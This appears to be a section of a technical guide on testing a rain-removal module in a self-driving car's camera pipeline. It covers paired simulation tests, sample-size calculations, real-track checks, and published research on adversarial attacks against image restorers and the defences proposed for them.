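In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) compared 82 variants of a driving model in simulation. Two measures of steering error that had done well in an earlier, simpler test had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56. The PDM score also did worse in their simulator than on its original data. Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors made when the model is uncertain, had a correlation of 0.69.

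SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and came third on the PDM score, but it came only fifth in closed-loop driving because Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. A rain remover that creates false pedestrians could similarly make the car more cautious, and a score based mainly on avoiding collisions might not reveal this fault.

An engineer could calculate the PDM score for the whole pipeline with the rain remover on and off. But *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that NAVSIM supplies sensor data only twice per second. A run of five missed frames at 30 frames per second lasts a sixth of a second and could fall entirely between two samples. To catch such a run, the engineer would need a recording at the full frame rate. Even then, given the evidence above, offline scores are better for rejecting weak modules than for approving strong ones.

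### A paired test of the rain remover

For the modules that remain, the most direct test is to run the same closed-loop scenario twice, once with the rain remover and once without it. In the running example, the pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead. Both runs in a pair use the same street, clothing, walking speed, rain and random seed, and these vary between pairs so that the test covers many encounters.

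The run with the rain remover must include the module's real delay, measured on the car's own computer. The run without it should skip the module entirely, since a shorter delay is one of the benefits of leaving it out. A third run that adds the delay but leaves the image unchanged would separate the effect of the delay from the effect of changing the image. A fourth run with a retrained detector and no rain remover would test the main alternative.

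The engineer should choose one main outcome before the test, here whether the car hits the pedestrian. Other measurements help to explain the result:

- the speed at impact, or the remaining gap if the car stops in time
- the distance at which the tracker confirms the pedestrian
- the hardest braking
- the number of needless stops on routes where nobody crosses

### How many runs

Pairs in which both cars stop, or both collide, don't reveal any difference between the two versions. Let b be the share of pairs in which the car collides only without the rain remover, and c the share in which it collides only with it. The rain remover then lowers the collision rate by b − c. The number of pairs needed is approximately

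n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (b + c) / (b − c)² ≈ 7.85 · (b + c) / (b − c)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

Suppose the car collides in 10% of encounters without the rain remover and the engineer wants to detect a fall to 5%. If the module prevents collisions in 7% of encounters and causes new ones in 2%, then

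n = 7.85 · (0.07 + 0.02) / (0.07 − 0.02)² = 7.85 · 0.09 / 0.0025 ≈ 283 pairs

or 566 runs. At 20 seconds each, they take just over three hours of simulated driving. The table shows how the number changes under other assumptions, all invented.

| Collision rate without → with the module | Prevented (b) | Newly caused (c) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 10% | 12% | 2% | 110 |
| 10% → 5% | 5% | 0% | 157 |
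| 10% → 5% | 7% | 2% | 283 |
| 10% → 8% | 4% | 2% | 1,178 |
| 1% → 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2,826 |

A typical result for the 283 pairs would be 20 collisions prevented and 6 caused. The estimated reduction in the collision rate is then 14 out of 283, or 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 8.4. The engineer should also replay the six new collisions, because each shows a way the module can cause a fatal crash that the car would otherwise have avoided.

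Pairing saves runs only if the two runs in a pair are alike. If random variation made their outcomes independent, b would be 9.5% and c 4.5%, and the test would need 440 pairs instead of 283. An engineer can check how much the outcomes vary by running some scenarios twice with the same version and counting how often the outcome changes.

Showing that the module does no harm in dry weather takes more work. Suppose 2% of dry encounters end in a collision with either version, and the outcomes differ in 1% of pairs, half in each direction. To rule out an increase of one percentage point, with a 5% risk of error and an 80% chance of success, the engineer needs

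n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · 0.01 / 0.01² ≈ 618 pairs

A continuous outcome needs fewer runs. If the rain remover lets the car stop 1 m earlier on average, and this difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 4 m, then 126 pairs are enough. But the car can stop earlier on average and still collide more often, for example if the rain remover helps in easy encounters and erases the pedestrian in a few hard ones.

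These tests measure whether the module helps in the chosen scenarios, but none of them can show that the car meets the requirement derived earlier of at most 1 failure in 10,000 encounters. Difficult scenarios give more information per run. To estimate the effect on all driving, an engineer then has to weight the results by how often each scenario occurs on the road.

### Repeating the comparison on a real car

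Real vehicles allow far fewer runs. *RACF* (2026), which tests a module that corrects distance measurements on a small model car, reports 30 runs per setting. The success rate in one setting was 80%, but with only 30 runs the 95% interval is about 63% to 90%. With 30 runs for each version of the pipeline, an engineer could reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 50% to about 18%. A difference between three failures and none could easily be due to chance.

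A real-car test is therefore better for checking the simulation than for measuring a small benefit. The engineer can repeat a few dozen simulated encounters on a closed track with a soft dummy, and compare when the tracker confirms the dummy and where the car stops in both settings. If the rain remover helps in the simulator but not on the track, the engineer should not trust the simulated result.

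Adding artificial rain to the live camera images delays the pipeline. The rain effect in the Passat study takes 40 ms per image, so it would add more delay than the rain remover, which takes 23 ms. The engineer has to give both versions the same extra delay and remember that the real car would react sooner.

Artificial rain also leaves the road dry, so some of the runs should take place in real rain. Strict pairs are impossible there because the weather never repeats exactly. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco alternated between their original and retrained systems in real conditions, so that a change in the weather would affect both. Tests on a wet track could do the same by turning the rain remover on in every other run.

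## Testing against deliberate attack

An attacker who wants the car to miss a pedestrian can study the pipeline and look for the change to the image that harms it most, whereas rain and sensor noise don't depend on how the pipeline works. Such a change, called an adversarial disturbance, can be too faint for people to notice.

### Why a chosen disturbance does more harm than noise

In the earlier sensitivity example, the detector's confidence changes by at most 0.02 per grey level. If 1,000 pixels share this effect equally, each one raises or lowers the confidence by 0.00002 per grey level. When every pixel changes by 10 grey levels in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the confidence typically moves by 0.006. An adversary can change each pixel by the same amount but choose the directions so that every change lowers the confidence. The confidence then falls by 0.2, about 32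 times the typical random change, which takes it from 0.70 to the threshold of 0.50.

The same pattern holds for real networks, which are more complex. *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing* (2025) reports that random noise harmed haze removers less than deliberately designed disturbances did, even when the noise was allowed to be larger. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, however many images the test uses.

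Most of the experiments below change the image digitally. To do the same on the road, an attacker would need access to the car's software or would have to produce the effect physically, for example with a printed pattern or projected light, which is harder.

### Denoisers that failed as defences

Denoisers can be tried as a defence against adversarial disturbances, which resemble noise. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found that an ordinary denoiser leaves a small part of the disturbance, which the image classifier then amplifies until it misclassifies the image. They trained their denoiser to preserve the classifier's output instead of the pixels, and it won a competition for defences by a large margin.

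Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then tested the denoiser with disturbances designed against it and the classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0%, with no pixel changed by more than 4 grey levels. Existing techniques were enough, because a denoiser followed by a classifier is a single, longer network. Accuracy also fell to 0% with a second defence, which shuffles some pixels at random before denoising.

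The earlier claims of security assumed an adversary who knew about the classifier but not about the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini consider such security useless in practice, since any serious attacker would account for a defence. *CAAD 2018* (2018) points out that the guided denoiser resisted perturbations made for other models. That result is still valid, but it covers only a weak adversary.

Many other defences had the same problem. Searches for a harmful disturbance usually follow the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the model's error. A defence with a random or abrupt step can make the gradient misleading, so the search fails even though such disturbances exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences at one leading conference relied on this effect.

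Researchers then began to design adaptive tests, which are tailored to each defence, but often designed them badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive tests. They found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated.

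### Purification by diffusion models

Many recent defences use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds random noise to the input to mask the disturbance, then uses a diffusion model to remove both. Too little noise leaves the disturbance in place, while too much destroys the image's content.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) retested several purifiers on small photographs, using attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8 grey levels. Earlier tests had only approximated the gradient through the purifier. Lee and Kim calculated it directly, or through a shortened version of the purifier when memory ran out. The table shows the share of attacked images that the classifier still got right.

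| Defence | Earlier kind of test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | 47.2% | 0% |

Another defence, SODEF, made the system easier to attack, lowering the classifier's score in the stronger test from 53.7% to 49.3%.

Later work has lowered the figures further. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a version of DiffPure under a newer attack that uses smooth, natural-looking changes. TARO's own purifier did substantially better, but its developers ran the test. Given the thirteen failures, it would be wise to wait for an independent test before relying on that result.

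Thorough tests also take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on a purifier with only nine diffusion steps. The attack processed 16 images per day on each A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, the 512 images Lee and Kim used would take 32 days on one card. *ADBM* (2024), which also found earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient, argues that thorough testing is worth the computation because it avoids a false sense of security.

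Purification is too slow for a car. *DRIFT* (2025) measured 5.5 to 17.1 seconds per image for DiffPure, depending on how much noise it added. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 76 m in 5.5 seconds, almost twice the distance at which the pedestrian comes into view. *NADD* (2026) reports 1.2 to 24.7 seconds for a newer purifier. *DBLP* (2025) cuts the time to 0.2 seconds and calls real-time use feasible, but 0.2 seconds is still six camera frames. These tests also use images much smaller than a 1920 by 1080 frame.

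### The restorer as a target

Adding a restorer to remove rain gives an adversary another network to attack. In *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested six rain removers on street scenes with synthetic rain. They used two kinds of disturbance, one meant to change the pixels of the restored image as much as possible and the other to change the features that a separate pretrained network extracts from it. They averaged the scores under attack over disturbance limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels.

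| Rain remover | PSNR, no attack | PSNR, pixel attack | Pedestrian AP, pixel attack | PSNR, feature attack | Pedestrian AP, feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JORDER-E | 32.5 dB | 12.9 dB | 0.651 | 20.2 dB | 0.601 |
| RCDNet | 31.4 dB | 13.2 dB | 0.631 | 20.4 dB | 0.543 |
| MPRNet | 36.3 dB | 12.8 dB | 0.722 | 20.1 dB | 0.675 |
| PReNet | 33.1 dB | 13.1 dB | 0.606 | 20.5 dB | 0.640 |
| UMRL | 30.2 dB | 12.0 dB | 0.609 | 19.0 dB | 0.455 |
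| RESCAN | 34.9 dB | 11.1 dB | 0.607 | 20.4 dB | 0.638 |

Under the pixel attack, every rain remover produced images with a lower PSNR than the unprocessed rainy images, which had a PSNR of 19.7 dB. PSNR was 7 to 9 dB higher under the feature attack than under the pixel attack, yet pedestrian AP was lower for four of the six networks. Judged by PSNR alone, the feature attack would have seemed much milder. Some of the smaller AP differences could be due to chance, since there were only 100 test images.

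Yu and colleagues also found that heavy rain makes a disturbance harder to notice. The rain remover may therefore be easiest to attack when the car needs it.

More than one kind of restorer has this weakness. In the dehazing study, changing a single pixel of the input lowered the PSNR of the whole output by 1 to 2.8 dB. In *Potential Auto-driving Threat*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) built one disturbance that works on many rainy images, so an attacker wouldn't have to compute a new one for each frame. *Quaternion-Hadamard Network* (2025) found that putting another denoiser in front failed to repair the damage fully and often added artefacts.

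The harm from an attack also depends on the downstream task. *NIC-RobustBench* (2025) tested attacks on learned image compression, which rewrites every pixel much as a restorer does. The attacks significantly degraded object detection but barely affected classification and depth estimation.

Changes to a model's architecture can remove some of this weakness. When Yu and colleagues added one type of attention module to RCDNet, pedestrian AP under the feature attack rose from 0.543 to 0.684, and image quality without an attack improved slightly.

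### Defences compared on two driving tasks

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on two tasks. One was detecting stop signs with YOLOv8. The other was estimating the distance to the car ahead with the driving model of OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system with open-source software.

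Three of the defences process the image. Median blurring applies the median filter described earlier, bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values more coarsely, and randomization resizes, pads or adds noise to the image at random. A fourth repairs the image with a diffusion model called DiffPIR. Adversarial training instead retrains the perception model on attacked images, here a mixture from four attacks. (A sixth method, contrastive learning, brought modest gains on stop signs.)

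The table covers random noise and Auto-PGD, a strong deliberate attack. Distance errors are averages in metres, and a positive error means the car ahead seems farther away than it is.

| Defence | Noise: error within 20 m | Noise: error at 60–80 m | Noise: stop-sign mAP | Auto-PGD: error within 20 m | Auto-PGD: error at 60–80 m | Auto-PGD: stop-sign mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.14 | 70.5 | 34.45 | 8.49 | 95.1 |
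| Median blurring | −0.02 | −1.89 | 94.6 | 25.57 | 2.20 | 98.8 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 1.66 | −2.57 | 70.2 | 28.87 | 0.94 | 93.8 |
| Randomization | 4.51 | −24.18 | 83.0 | 5.04 | −21.25 | 93.4 |
| Diffusion repair | −1.06 | −5.27 | 99.5 | 4.98 | −3.77 | 99.5 |
| Adversarial training | 0.25 | −43.04 | 90.6 | 5.84 | 1.47 | 87.9 |

Without a defence, Auto-PGD made a car within 20 m seem 34 m farther away than it was, which could stop the system from braking. Diffusion repair cut this error to about 5 m.

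Under random noise, some defences improved stop-sign detection but worsened distance estimation. Randomization raised stop-sign mAP by more than 12 points, but it changed the distance error from negligible to 4.5 m at close range and −24 m at long range. Diffusion repair raised mAP to 99.5 and also made distance estimates worse. A stop sign remains recognizable after a small change in size, but a 10% change in a car's apparent size shifts a size-based distance estimate by 7 m when the car is 70 m away. Testing a defence only on stop signs would therefore miss the harm to distance estimation.

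Some of the figures should be read with caution. The distance errors are signed averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The −43 m error for adversarial training looks odd because the same model's error at that range was below 1.5 m under all three designed attacks. Noise also harmed stop-sign detection more than Auto-PGD did, which suggests that Auto-PGD was a weak attack on that task.

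The larger problem is that Chen and colleagues prepared the attacked images in advance and did not adapt them to each image-processing or diffusion defence. The results therefore apply only to an adversary who doesn't know about the defence. The guided denoiser had also looked strong in that case. Diffusion repair took 1 to 2 seconds per image, which they call unacceptable, compared with about 20 ms for the simpler image processing. They favour adversarial training, which adds no processing time but can fail on unfamiliar attacks. The stop-sign detector trained only on printed-pattern attacks scored 40.8 mAP on images from a simple gradient attack, while the original detector scored 72.7.

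### What component tests miss

Chen and colleagues measured perception outputs but did not let the attacked models drive, which is typical of the field. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving vehicles and found that 74.6% of the works tested only components. For camera-based object detection, 7.4% included a test of the whole system. Only three of the eight papers on defences included tests against an attacker who knew about the defence.

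*PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulation platform meant to make system-level tests easier. Its survey of 23 attacks on camera perception found that 20 (87%) had been tested only at the component level. The two surveys share several researchers and cover many of the same papers, so they are not independent. Both cover work only up to about 2021, but *AD2* (2026) still describes most work as testing modules in isolation.

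Testing a component alone can exaggerate the danger of an attack. In a competition on the PASS platform, teams designed patches to hide a truck from a simulated car. One patch fooled the detector more than 60% of the time, but the car did not crash because the tracker kept tracking the truck, much as it did with the altered stop signs described earlier. Wong, Fung and colleagues (2025) found in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* that some driving systems have controllers and rules that can override the model's output when an attack fools it.

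Testing a module in isolation can hide danger. *RobustE2E* (2024) found that adding noise to one module of a driving model degraded every later task, and that errors grew further when the model controlled a vehicle.

### Attacking a lane-keeping system at different points

*Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* (Dinashi, 2026) examines how the effect of an attack on a simulated car in closed loop depends on where the attack enters the system. One network marks the lane in the camera image, and a second calculates the steering angle from the image and the marked lane. Dinashi added disturbances designed against each network in turn. In one variant, the altered image also reached the steering network. Dinashi mainly measured how often the attack made the car fail and how soon.

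Disturbances aimed at the steering network quickly caused failures, while those aimed at the lane detector had to be much larger for a similar effect. Random noise of the same size as the designed disturbances had a negligible effect on steering. Training only the steering network adversarially made the car safer in closed loop.

This is one system in one simulator, with no restorer. But a car may also send its restored image to several models, such as a pedestrian detector and a lane detector. The engineer should find out which model fails first when the restorer is under attack, since hardening that model may help more than hardening the restorer.

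### A minimum test

A minimum test of the rain remover needs four kinds of input, each run with the module on and off, and an outcome measured for the whole car. The table gives invented collision rates, with 200 simulated encounters per cell. All disturbances have the same size limit.

| Input | Rain remover off | Rain remover on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1% | 1% |
| Random noise | 1% | 1% |
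| Disturbance designed against the detector alone (restorer unknown) | 40% | 15% |
| Disturbance designed against the whole pipeline (restorer known) | 40% | 55% |

With the module off, the detector is the first network in the pipeline, so the last two rows are the same test. An adversary who knows about the rain remover will use the stronger disturbance, so the fair comparison is between the worst results in each column, 40% and 55%. The module therefore makes the car easier to attack, by 15 percentage points (95% interval about 5 to 25). The third row alone would make the module look like a good defence.

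The clean row matters because a purifier can alter images that nobody has attacked. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that simple filters leave clean images nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers change them markedly.

The engineer can also use the last row to check the test itself. An adversary who knows about the restorer could reuse the disturbance from the row above, so the collision rate in the last row should be at least as high. If it is lower, the search for a harmful disturbance has failed and the engineer needs a better search. Even a search that passes this check gives only a lower limit on the harm an adversary could do. The engineer should repeat the search whenever the restorer or the detector changes, preferably with testers who did not build either.
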